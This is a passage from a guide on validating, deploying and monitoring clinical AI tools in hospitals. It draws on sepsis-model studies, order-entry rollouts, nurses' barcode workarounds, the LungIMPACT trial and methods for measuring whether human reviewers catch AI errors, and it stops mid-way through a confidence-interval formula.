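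The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from that period because they were unreliable. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%. Doctors may recognise many of these cases without help, but a hospital should know that it can't rely on the model to catch them.

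PPV also depends on whether researchers count patient stays or individual scores. At Emory, 25% of flagged stays involved sepsis, but only 4% of individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before its onset. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's PPV is per patient or per alert.

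By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one. Epic said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies Patel and colleagues included were mostly of its first-generation models, and that it also advises customers to validate models locally. The company and its critics therefore agree that each hospital should run its own test.

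### Local validation on past cases

The easiest way to start is to test the tool on past cases. The hypothetical hospital could run it on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and have clinicians compare each output with the patient's record. At three minutes each, the comparisons would take 50 hours. The clinicians need to agree beforehand on what counts as wrong, so that they aren't tempted to excuse errors once they see the tool's score.

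The tool must also use only information that existed at the time. If it can read a diagnosis that a doctor entered the next day, it may look much more accurate than it will be in use, as happened with the sepsis model. If the vendor has adjusted the tool to the hospital's data, the test must use different patients. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained Epic's new model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

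The hospital expects 5% of outputs to be wrong, or about 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Chance alone could easily produce any number between 37 and 63, so the hospital could set its limit at 63. A tool with a true error rate of 5% would then pass about 97% of the time, but one with a rate of 8% would pass only about 3% of the time.

A smaller test would give a much less precise estimate. If clinicians found five errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The estimate for a ward that supplies only 100 of the 1,000 cases would be just as uncertain, so the hospital should check extra cases from any ward where errors would be especially dangerous.

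Local validation can't show whether the live connection will deliver the right data, how many outputs will arrive at nine in the morning, or what reviewers will do with them.

### Shadow mode on live cases

In shadow mode, the system runs on live data but nobody making decisions sees its outputs. Dutta and colleagues did this with version 2 of the sepsis model before Mass General Brigham decided whether to use it. Between March and August 2024, the software calculated and stored patients' scores every 15 minutes during 198,494 visits and stays.

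At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases but flagged 21.2% of all patients. Only 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under the definition the model was trained on, so staff would have had to assess nearly nine to find one case. That share fell to 6.8% under the definition used for reporting hospital quality and 5.9% under the one used for national surveillance. The median warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

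A hospital could use such figures to estimate the workload before any nurse received an alert, but it has to collect them before staff depend on the system. Wong and colleagues couldn't test both versions silently because their hospitals already relied on the alerts. This may have made their results too favourable, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis.

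For the hypothetical hospital, four weeks of shadow mode would produce about 16,800 outputs. Staff could count them by hour, look for cases that should have produced an output but didn't, and check a random 1,000 for errors. They would also need a rule for telling the ward if they found a patient in danger.

Shadow mode doesn't test human review, because no reviewer sees the outputs. The tool could perform as expected for a month and then go live with reviewers who miss most of its errors. Dutta and colleagues also caution that good results in shadow mode don't necessarily mean patients will benefit.

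*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) groups local validation and shadow mode as evaluation close to real use. This overview of 25 reviews found plenty of advice on overseeing clinical AI after development, but little evidence from systems in routine care. Hospitals have good reasons to run these tests, but there is no proof of how much harm the tests prevent.

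### Simulated cases with the real reviewers

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the hospital has to show them outputs it knows are wrong. Errors found during local validation and shadow mode are ideal because the tool actually made them. Staff can mix these with correct outputs in a copy of the live software, using invented names, and ask the people who will do the job to review the whole set on the real screen at the planned pace.

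The mix of correct and wrong outputs should match ordinary work. If a third of the cases were wrong, reviewers would soon learn to expect errors. Suppose the hospital gives each of six reviewers a full day's work of 140 outputs, of which seven are wrong. Together they would review 840 outputs, including 42 errors, in 42 hours of combined reviewing time.

The pass mark should depend on how well staff do the work without the tool. Suppose staff make six comparable errors in 600 cases by hand. With the tool, 30 of the day's 600 outputs are wrong, so reviewers have to catch at least 24 of them, or 80%, to let through no more than six. To pass the simulation, they would need to catch at least 34 of the 42 errors.

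Reviewers who caught 34 errors might still have a true catch rate of between about 67% and 90%, and at 67% about ten errors a day would get through. The test can reliably identify reviewers who catch only a third of errors, as in the experiment with doctors in Baltimore and Washington, but it can't distinguish a catch rate of 75% from one of 80%. A second day of testing with new cases would narrow the range.

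A simulation can also show which tasks cause trouble. In *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change*, small groups of nurses performed medication tasks in three rounds during a change of record system. In the first round, only two of 12 nurses completed a task involving intravenous fluids. Most tasks went better after the new system arrived, but the success rate for one involving system downtime dropped to a third of its previous level, which an average across tasks would have hidden.

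People probably take more care when they know they are being tested, and a one-day test can't show how attentive they will be after six months. The hospital should treat the simulated catch rate as optimistic and keep testing after go-live.

### Pass criteria for the hypothetical hospital

The table assumes that the hospital has hired the six reviewers it needs. The limit is 700 outputs a day, which five reviewers can check, so they can still check them all if one of the six is ill.

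| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients | Whether live data arrive correctly, or how people review outputs | No more than 63 of 1,000 past cases have wrong outputs. |
| Shadow mode for four weeks | Accuracy on live data, daily volume, peaks and missing outputs | Anything about human review | No more than 63 of 1,000 sampled outputs are wrong, no day exceeds 700 outputs, and every eligible case produces one. |
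| Simulated day | Whether reviewers catch errors in the time they have | Whether they will stay as careful for months | Reviewers finish on time, catch at least 34 of 42 errors and reject no more than 40 of 798 correct outputs. |

The limit on rejecting correct outputs stops reviewers from passing the test by rejecting everything that looks slightly odd. During the simulated day, technical staff should also confirm that every accepted output reaches its destination and that no unaccepted one does, including after midnight. Shadow mode can't test this because it doesn't deliver anything. VA's unknown queue lost orders at this step.

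The three tests take about 142 hours of clinicians' time, roughly as much as five days of ordinary review. If the system fails a test, the hospital should repeat that test with new cases after the repair, because the vendor or the reviewers may remember the old ones.

### Readiness at George Eliot Hospital

A hospital can complete its paperwork and still skip much of this work. Adesuyi and colleagues found this in their September 2026 study of the fracture and prostate projects at George Eliot Hospital. Information governance was complete in both projects by go-live or the start of the pilot, but monitoring and stop rules scored only 40% and 20%, and local validation scored 67% and 50%. The team links these gaps to lower confidence in unusual cases and to monitoring that staff had to arrange as problems came up.

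The percentages are less precise than they look. The team gave each item one point if it was present, half a point if partly present and nothing if absent. Monitoring had only five items, so the difference between 40% and 20% is a single item.

The main limitation is that the team derived the checklist from the same two projects it then scored, so it was bound to find gaps. Nobody scored the projects independently. Both tools read medical images at a single hospital trust, so the results may not apply to a tool that drafts notes.

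Adesuyi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise against using the scores as pass marks. They plan to have local teams at other trusts score new projects, then see whether the gaps those teams find predict later trouble. Until then, a hospital can use the checklist as an agenda for its go-live meeting. It should add the reviewers' catch rate, because staff can complete every training item without anyone knowing how many errors they catch.

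## Going live without losing the agreed oversight

An acceptance test shows that reviewers can follow the oversight design on a day the hospital has set aside for it. On an ordinary day, a patient may arrive before anyone has registered them, a scanner's battery may die, or staff on three wards may want their outputs at once. When a step in the design doesn't fit the situation, staff still have to look after the patient. They can wait, skip the step, or find a way to get past it in the software without doing what it was for.

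Hospitals met this problem when they introduced computerised order entry, in which doctors order drugs and tests on a computer instead of on paper. They bought the software to prevent errors, but the death rate at one children's hospital rose after the hospital started using it.

### Three children's hospitals with the same vendor

Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) lists several children's hospitals that installed order entry from Cerner, the company that later sold Veterans Affairs its record system. Pittsburgh started in 2002, Seattle in 2003, and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in Palo Alto, California, in 2007.

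Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, expected computerized order entry to reduce deaths among children transferred to Pittsburgh from other hospitals, but found that mortality rose. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found no increase in mortality in Seattle's intensive care unit. In 2010, a team led by Christopher Longhurst, Packard's chief medical information officer, reported a decrease in mortality across the whole hospital.

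| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Palo Alto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 transferred children | 2,533 intensive care admissions | 97,495 hospital discharges |
| Period compared | 13 months before, 5 after | 13 months before, 13 after | Almost 7 years before, 18 months after |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |
| Adjusted result | Odds of death 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55) | No significant change | 20% lower (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 40%) |

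The Pittsburgh hospital switched over completely in six days and changed much more than its software. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, report that staff could no longer send orders until a child had arrived and been registered. The hospital also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, and doctors now wrote orders further away from nurses.

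Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, said in 2006 that ordering for a child arriving in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, while a written order had taken seconds. The doctor couldn't add another order while a pharmacist was working on one. Nurses used to take urgent drugs straight from a machine near the bedside, but now had to wait for the order to go through the computer.

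Most of these steps made sense for an ordinary patient. Registration ties an order to the right child, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose. But for a child who needs several drugs within minutes, the delay can be more dangerous than the errors the steps prevent.

AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* describes how Seattle planned for such cases, with ready-made order sets that saved time, a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and an emphasis on doctors and nurses talking face to face.

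Longhurst explained Palo Alto's approach in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010). The hospital spent 18 months on planning and ran the order-entry software alongside the paper process before relying on it. It enabled few alerts and sent those about drug interactions to pharmacists instead of doctors. For six months after go-live, it kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper because staff couldn't register the babies fast enough. Pittsburgh had faced much the same problem with transferred children.

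Palo Alto also switched over all at once, so a gradual rollout can't explain its better result, but preparation may. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* (Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) puts Pittsburgh's preparation at three months.

### What the death rates can and can't show

Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The Pittsburgh study also compared five months with thirteen, so the two periods covered different seasons. According to Longhurst, the extra deaths all came in the first three months after go-live.

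Seattle's study included only 284 transferred children, the group most like Pittsburgh's. Their death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which implies between 18 and 27 deaths in total. A study that small could easily miss a real change in either direction.

The confidence interval for the Palo Alto result ranges from almost no improvement to a very large one. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford acknowledges in *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) that its other initiatives may have contributed to the improvement. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, call the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because the two differed so much in both research and rollout.

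Results for other patients vary too. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* found no significant change in deaths among critically ill patients older than 12. *Impact of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) on length of stay* (Lyons, Sward and colleagues, 2016) found lower mortality in a study of 66,186 patients.

Longhurst concluded that how a hospital introduces software matters more than the software itself. Having led a successful rollout, Longhurst had some reason to favor that conclusion, but it is consistent with the Leapfrog tests, in which scores depended little on the vendor.

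Sutcliffe and colleagues looked for patterns in 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children, three of which suggested possible harm. Two of these, including Pittsburgh's, used packages that nobody had adapted for children, and none of the three reported involving staff in the design. The review relied partly on the trial researchers' own explanations of their results, and hospitals may have taken steps that the papers didn't mention.

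The same review found that researchers in 15 trials praised features that help a doctor write an order, such as dose calculators, while those in only four praised automatic checks, such as alerts and mandatory fields. Pittsburgh's system had many such checks but little help with writing orders. A buyer planning oversight can apply this finding by putting the evidence next to an AI output before adding another box for the reviewer to tick.

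### Why nurses stick barcodes on carts

When a designed step gets in the way, staff often invent a workaround, an unofficial way to get the work done without it. Some of the best evidence comes from nurses' use of barcodes. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the software checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct.

In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues published *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, a study of how nurses used these systems. They documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them round together. The causes included unreadable wristbands, drugs without barcodes, failing batteries and unreliable wireless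 connections.

Koppel's team found that nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medications they charted. These figures understate how often the safeguard failed, because a nurse who scans a copy of a patient's barcode on a cart may trigger no alert. The code matches, so the log shows a successful check even though nobody has confirmed which patient is in the bed.

Many workarounds begin with a real defect. If a patient's wristband is too wet to scan, a nurse can scan a spare copy of the barcode and give the drug on time. But once the copy is on the cart, scanning it is quicker than walking to the bed, even when the wristband works. Punishing the nurse won't fix the defect, and replacing the wristbands may not end the habit, because it saves time.

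Later research describes similar problems. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* found that studies reported materials, system design and the work environment only as barriers. In *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, nurses left the computer in the corridor and memorised the drugs, or worked from a printout and signed the electronic record beforehand or afterwards. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* mentions nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. Reviewers of AI outputs could do the same if they had to fill in a form for every rejection.

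At the hypothetical hospital, managers could respond to a workaround by asking what it helped the reviewer get done. The examples below are invented.

| Workaround | Possible defect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer accepts outputs first and checks them after lunch. | The wards need 240 outputs by 11 a.m. | Move reviewers to the morning, or produce the less urgent outputs later. |
| Two reviewers share one login. | Logging in takes two minutes. | Let staff log in with a badge. |
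| A reviewer judges outputs from memory of the ward round. | The patient's record opens slowly in another window. | Show the relevant passage beside the output. |
| Reviewers edit a bad draft heavily instead of rejecting it. | Rejecting it means finding someone to write a new one. | Name the person who takes over rejected cases. |

The last workaround may be harmless, or even better for the patient, if the reviewer corrects everything. The first defeats the review, because a wrong output can reach a patient before anyone checks it.

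### Which parts of the oversight may change

Implementation scientists have long argued about how closely a site should copy a practice that worked elsewhere. Supporters of strict fidelity point out that the evidence applies to the practice researchers tested. If each site changes the practice, nobody knows whether it will still work, and many small changes can remove the part that mattered.

Supporters of local adaptation reply that a practice can't work unless it fits the place. Sutcliffe and colleagues found that all 14 studies that discussed this part of the rollout favoured changing the system after go-live in response to users' experience. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, Wenderott's review of 38 studies, lists 20 themes that appeared both as a help and as a hindrance. A feature that helped one department may therefore slow down another.

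CFIR's original 2009 version offered a compromise by separating an intervention's core components from an "adaptable periphery". It is hard to tell which parts of human review are core, because researchers have rarely tested them one at a time. A hospital can still judge by the safeguard's purpose. If changing an element could let a wrong output reach a patient without a proper check, staff shouldn't be able to change it on their own, but they can adapt the rest.

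| Fixed | Open to change |
|---|---|
| No output takes effect until a reviewer accepts it. | The order in which reviewers open outputs |
| The reviewer compares each output with the patient's record. | The screen layout and how the reviewer finds the evidence |
| A reviewer can reject an output without permission, and someone then does the work by hand. | Who does that work and how the reviewer hands it over |
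| Reviewers receive no more outputs than they have time to check. | Shifts, breaks and how the team divides the queue |

Fixed elements of oversight still need a plan for emergencies. The Seattle hospital kept a way to get drugs without the new system, and the Palo Alto hospital left some babies' orders on paper. The equivalent for AI is to let staff do urgent work without it. Letting them use its output unread would remove the review where a mistake could do the most harm.

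The hospital may later decide that reviewers needn't compare every output with the record. That may be reasonable for some low-risk outputs, but the clinical safety officer should approve the change and document the reason, so that the promised oversight doesn't change without a deliberate decision.

### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Even well-chosen rules need people to make them work. Duke University's health system built its own deep-learning tool, Sepsis Watch, to estimate emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke describe a team of clinicians, statisticians, data scientists and engineers formed in 2016. The tool went live in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*.

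Duke's rapid response nurses relayed the tool's warnings to emergency doctors. A nurse was now telling a doctor which patient to worry about, on the advice of software that neither could fully explain, and had to do so without seeming to challenge the doctor's judgment. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls this "repair work", because the tool had disrupted the usual relations between staff.

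Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, nurse practitioner Dina Sarro recalls being asked why the AI had singled out a patient: "I wouldn’t have a good answer because it’s based on an algorithm". Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules. PS News (2023) mentions new training materials and rules for communication.

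Elish and Watkins argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue such work. Their study describes the work at one health system and does not establish how many lives the work saved, but it shows why a buyer who copies only the software may not get Duke's results.

The hypothetical hospital can estimate some of this work in advance. If reviewers catch 80% of the 30 daily errors and wrongly reject 5% of the 570 correct outputs, they will reject about 53 outputs a day. If each rejection takes five minutes to explain and hand over, that adds almost four and a half hours to the 30 hours of review.

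Five reviewers have 35 hours between them, so they could just manage on a normal day. But the hospital had set its limit at 700 outputs, which would take all 35 hours to review and leave no time for handling rejections. Allowing for that time lowers the limit to about 610. Someone else also has to do the rejected work by hand, and the budget should include that person's time.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

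In the LungIMPACT trial, Woznitza and colleagues found that using AI to prioritise chest X-rays didn't speed up the lung cancer pathway. They analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. Staff could see its findings every day, so the trial tested prioritisation and did not compare AI with no AI.

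Prioritisation cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, though many of those scans were unrelated to the original X-ray. Among scans done within 14 days, which probably were related to it, the median was eight days in both groups. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

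Woznitza explains in UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that the bottleneck comes after the report, when patients need a scan, a clinic appointment and a specialist meeting. Only 477 patients had a CT within the recommended 72 hours. A hospital that plans its go-live around the review screen alone could run into the same bottleneck.

Experts reviewed 26,505 of the 28,261 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and found something that needed action in 4,994 (19%). The figure of 6,750 in the paper's abstract includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

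The researchers also looked back at the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

| Original reading | Patients with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both found something abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Only the human did | 22 | 50 |
| Only the AI did | 53 | 106 |
| Neither did | 33 | 177 |

The 53 patients whose X-rays only the AI had marked abnormal waited almost three times as long as those on whom the AI and the person reporting agreed. This doesn't prove that staff wrongly dismissed 53 cancers. The AI may have marked some X-rays abnormal because of an unrelated finding, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the person reporting. Some of the cancers may have been too small to identify on an X-ray. The researchers want to study this group further.

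The experts judged 11,284 of the AI's flags for shadows on the lung to be false, so sending every flagged patient for a scan could swamp the CT department. Always following the human's reading would take few resources, but it could leave some patients waiting.

As a compromise, a hospital could make the trial's procedure for reviewing disagreements permanent. In the trial, experts reviewed every disagreement that might indicate cancer or an emergency, such as a collapsed lung, but only a limited number of those about less serious findings.

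| Disagreement | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flags a possible emergency and the reader sees none. | A second reader looks at the image immediately. | The senior clinician on duty |
| The AI flags possible cancer and the reader dismisses it. | A second reader looks within two working days. | A chest radiologist |
| The reader finds something the AI missed. | The patient's care follows the reader's finding. | The reader |
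| They disagree about a minor finding. | The reader's report stands, and staff review a sample each month. | The reader |

The second reader should form a view before seeing the first reader's decision. With an independent second reading, the radiographers in Stavropoulou and colleagues' study could have dismissed a flag they doubted without carrying the risk alone.

Warnings about a deteriorating patient need a similar escalation route. If a nurse and a doctor disagree about a sepsis warning, the nurse should know whom to call next and how long to wait before calling.

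### Problems that appear early and late

Some problems with a system disappear as staff get used to it, but others take years to show. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted the findings of 67 papers on hospital systems by how long each system had been in use.

| Time since go-live | What studies in that period reported |
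|---|---|
| 0–6 months | Unclear recommendations, too little support for users, slower work |
| 7–12 months | Better user skills, but also distrust of the data behind recommendations, delays in care and new kinds of error |
| 2–5 years | Clinicians combining advice with their own judgment and rejecting advice that didn't fit |
| Over 5 years | Workarounds for the system's limits, and requests for further changes |

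Studies reported poor links with other software and a bad fit with daily work both early and later on. Updates to connected systems also disrupted decision support that had been working, in one case more than five years after go-live. No study from after the second year reported on factors such as user feedback, which suggests that hospitals stop asking users about the system just as workarounds become established.

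These periods are a rough guide, because the review compared different systems at different ages instead of following the same systems over time. Almost half of its data points came from the first six months. Workarounds can also start on the first day, even if researchers describe them years later. The review excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers because they didn't report when their data were collected.

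Newton and colleagues think the findings from years two to five support the idea that experience helps clinicians recognise a system's limits. That is encouraging, but clinicians who say they use their own judgment may still miss wrong outputs.

Users' reports about speed can also be misleading. *Workload and workflow implications* (Fletcher, Burns and colleagues, 2023) cites a system used in a children's clinic. About half of respondents said it slowed the clinic down, but informal timing at one site found no significant delay. A hospital should take such complaints seriously, since annoyed staff look for shortcuts, but it should time the work before paying for a faster server.

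### A go-live procedure

Order entry is hard to introduce one ward at a time, because patients move between wards and staff would have to look for orders in two places. An AI tool that drafts outputs is easier to phase in, because the other wards can keep working by hand. The hypothetical hospital could proceed as follows.

1. **Four weeks before:** Put the fixed elements on one page, with the name of the person who can approve a change to each. Ask reviewers and ward staff which patients can't wait for the normal process, and write down how to treat them without the tool. If this work runs late, as preparations did in the NHS imaging programme, postpone the start.
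2. **One week before:** Switch the tool off during a rehearsal and have staff do the work by hand. Follow a rejected output and a disputed one until someone has dealt with them.
3. **Weeks 1 and 2:** Start with wards that produce about 100 outputs a day. Have two reviewers check each output separately, which takes ten hours a day in total. Over ten days they should see about 50 errors, and can compare what each of them missed.
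4. **Every day in this period:** Keep someone near the reviewers who can change the software's settings. Hold a ten-minute meeting about what people had to work around, and promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering. Decide whether to repair the cause, permit the workaround or stop it.
5. **Weeks 3 and 4:** Go up to 300 outputs a day, with one reviewer for each. Do this only if no output has taken effect unreviewed, the wards get their outputs on time, and no known defect is pushing reviewers to bypass a fixed element. Veterans Affairs expanded its rollout before fixing known problems.
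6. **From week 5:** Go up to 600 outputs if the same conditions still hold. If they stop holding, return to the previous volume while the hospital or the vendor fixes the cause.
7. **After three months, after a year and every year after that:** Watch reviewers at work and ask again about workarounds. Do the same after any update to connected software. Give new reviewers the practice cases that the first group had, and name someone to keep this going after the project team leaves.

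## Measuring oversight after deployment

Once the project team has left, the hypothetical hospital's managers need a regular way to check that reviewers still catch errors. The override rate is the easiest figure to put on a dashboard, because the software already counts how often reviewers reject an output, but it reveals very little on its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends monitoring it along with false positives, patient outcomes and several other indicators.

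As with the acceptance rate, perfect reviewers and reviewers who reject outputs at random can have the same override rate, because it combines three quantities:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × wrongful rejection rate

The wrongful rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. For simplicity, the formula counts a correction as a rejection. A manager who knows only the override rate can't work out the other three figures, and very different situations can produce an override rate of 5%.

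| Situation, per 1,000 outputs | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch every error. | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers reject outputs at random. | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| An update doubles the errors, and reviewers catch half. | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The software improves, but reviewers are overcautious. | 20 | 14 | 36 | 6 |

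### What researchers have counted

Research on alerts has relied heavily on alert counts and override rates. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a way to establish whether clinicians have alert fatigue. Only one review defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Some reviews may have covered the same studies, so these figures are a rough guide to what researchers measure.

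Ray and colleagues propose a different measure. A hospital would first establish a baseline, the share of alerts that clinicians appropriately accept or override, depending on the patient. It would then look for a statistically significant and lasting fall from that baseline, after allowing for other influences such as a busy season. A bigger fall would mean more fatigue. The researchers describe the idea as hypothetical. Validating it would require checking whether such falls occur when clinicians receive more alerts, or when they are overloaded, desensitised or distrustful.

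A better measure could also help a hospital choose the right fix. If clinicians override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, they may have stopped telling the types apart, and removing irrelevant alerts could help. If they wrongly override mainly one type, such as drug-interaction warnings, they may be underestimating the danger. Ray and colleagues suggest that showing the severity more clearly might then work better than making the alert more selective, since that could remove warnings patients need.

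The hypothetical hospital could apply this measure to AI drafts by using the catch rate from its first three months as the baseline. But if reviewers were inattentive from the first day, there would be no fall to detect, so the hospital also needs a fixed minimum, such as the 80% catch rate it calculated before go-live.

Many trials of clinical decision support software don't report how often clinicians used it. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found 443 trials that otherwise met its criteria, but only 55 (12.4%) reported uptake, the number of times clinicians used the software divided by the number of times they could have. A guideline for reporting digital health trials appeared in 2011, but the share of trials reporting uptake was only slightly higher afterwards (13.2%, compared with 11.9% before).

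In the trials that reported uptake, the pooled rate was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Results varied widely, partly because some trials counted any clinician who had used the software at least once. When a trial finds that decision support didn't help patients, a buyer should therefore ask whether clinicians ignored good advice, followed poor advice or never opened the software. Kouri and colleagues found higher uptake where teams had checked the quality of the patient data behind the advice, and where they had dealt with other barriers to changing practice.

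### Five measures for the hypothetical hospital

A small set of measures can cover most of what the override rate leaves out.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs rejected or corrected ÷ wrong outputs reviewed | Seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the queue | The seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. |
| Wrongful rejection rate | Correct outputs rejected ÷ correct outputs reviewed | A second clinician's check of a random sample of rejections | Clinicians may disagree about what is correct. |
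| Review time | Outputs accepted faster than a set minimum ÷ outputs accepted | The software's log | An output can be open on the screen while nobody reads it. |
| Coverage | Outputs a reviewer opened and accepted before they took effect ÷ all outputs that took effect | The log, compared with patients' records | Opening an output doesn't mean comparing it with the evidence. |
| Agreement on blind second review | Outputs on which two reviewers make the same decision ÷ outputs both review | A random sample, with the first decision hidden from the second reviewer | Both reviewers can miss the same error. |

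Calculating the wrongful rejection rate also requires a second clinician to check a sample of rejections. Suppose reviewers reject 53 outputs a day, and the second clinician finds that 54 of 100 sampled rejections were correct. That suggests about 29 wrongful rejections a day, or 5% of the roughly 570 correct outputs.

For review time, the table uses a minimum because an average can hide hasty reviews. If reviewers spend ten seconds on half of the outputs and almost six minutes on the other half, the average is three minutes, the time a proper review takes. The hospital can set the minimum by timing careful reviewers on the simplest outputs.

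The total used to calculate coverage must come from patients' records, because an output that skips the review queue may be missing from the queue's log. If the hospital took both the total and the number reviewed from that log, coverage would appear to be 100% no matter how many outputs had bypassed review.

Tracking the measures together also shows when improving one worsens another. If managers push reviewers to catch more errors, the wrongful rejection rate may rise, and if they push for speed, the catch rate may fall. The hospital should break the results down by ward and type of output because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns, a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one group of patients.

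### What a blind second review can show

Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 400 outputs. Each correctly rejects 14, and they have ten of those rejections in common, so they agree on 392 outputs, or 98%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they would still have agreed on about 93% if each had rejected 14 outputs at random.

A better use of the results is to test each reviewer against the errors the other found. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 14, which suggests a catch rate of 71%. If the two miss errors independently, the sample contains about 20 errors (14 × 14 / 10). They found 18 between them, so both missed about two. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then seeing how many marked ones they catch again.

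The real catch rate is probably lower, because both reviewers will tend to miss errors that are hard for anyone to spot. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 14 errors to test the first reviewer on, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%.

A hospital can also compare clinicians' judgments with the AI's to find where they disagree. The checklist by Adesuyi and colleagues drew on a study of such disagreements during the rollout of the fracture tool. This comparison can reveal useful cases, but not AI errors that the clinician accepted, because the two judgments then agree.

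### Seeded errors and airport X-rays

Airports have long faced the problem of testing people who look for something rare. Security staff may screen bags for years without seeing a bomb, so airports can't use real bombs to measure how well staff find them. Many airports instead use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag.

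A screener who spots the threat presses a button. The software reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener clears the bag instead, the software shows what they missed. The airport learns how often screeners detect threats during ordinary shifts, and the screeners get practice and immediate feedback.

A hospital can do the same with AI outputs, but an accepted output is normally sent on, for example to a patient's record or the pharmacy. The hypothetical hospital could protect patients as follows.

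1. A clinician who doesn't work as a reviewer chooses a mistake the tool has really made, then introduces a similar one into a current output that isn't urgent. For example, the clinician might change a dose.
2. The software places the altered output in the normal queue. It blocks that output from records, orders and messages whatever the reviewer decides.
3. As soon as the reviewer decides, the screen reveals the test and explains the error. It also does this if the reviewer clicks a button to query the output, so that nobody phones the ward about a false dose.
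4. The original output goes to another reviewer for an ordinary check.
5. At the end of each day, a named person accounts for every seeded error. If one is missing, or has appeared anywhere outside the queue, the hospital suspends the tests until it finds out why.

The clinical safety officer should approve this procedure and add its risks to the hazard log. Technical staff should first try it with invented patients, because it depends on the block in step 2. If the vendor can't provide a reliable block, the hospital should test reviewers only in a separate copy of the software.

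### Working out the catch rate

Suppose the hospital has told its board that reviewers catch 85% of errors. Over three months it seeds 60 errors among about 54,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 42. The catch rate is 42/60, or 70%, but chance affects any sample this small. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

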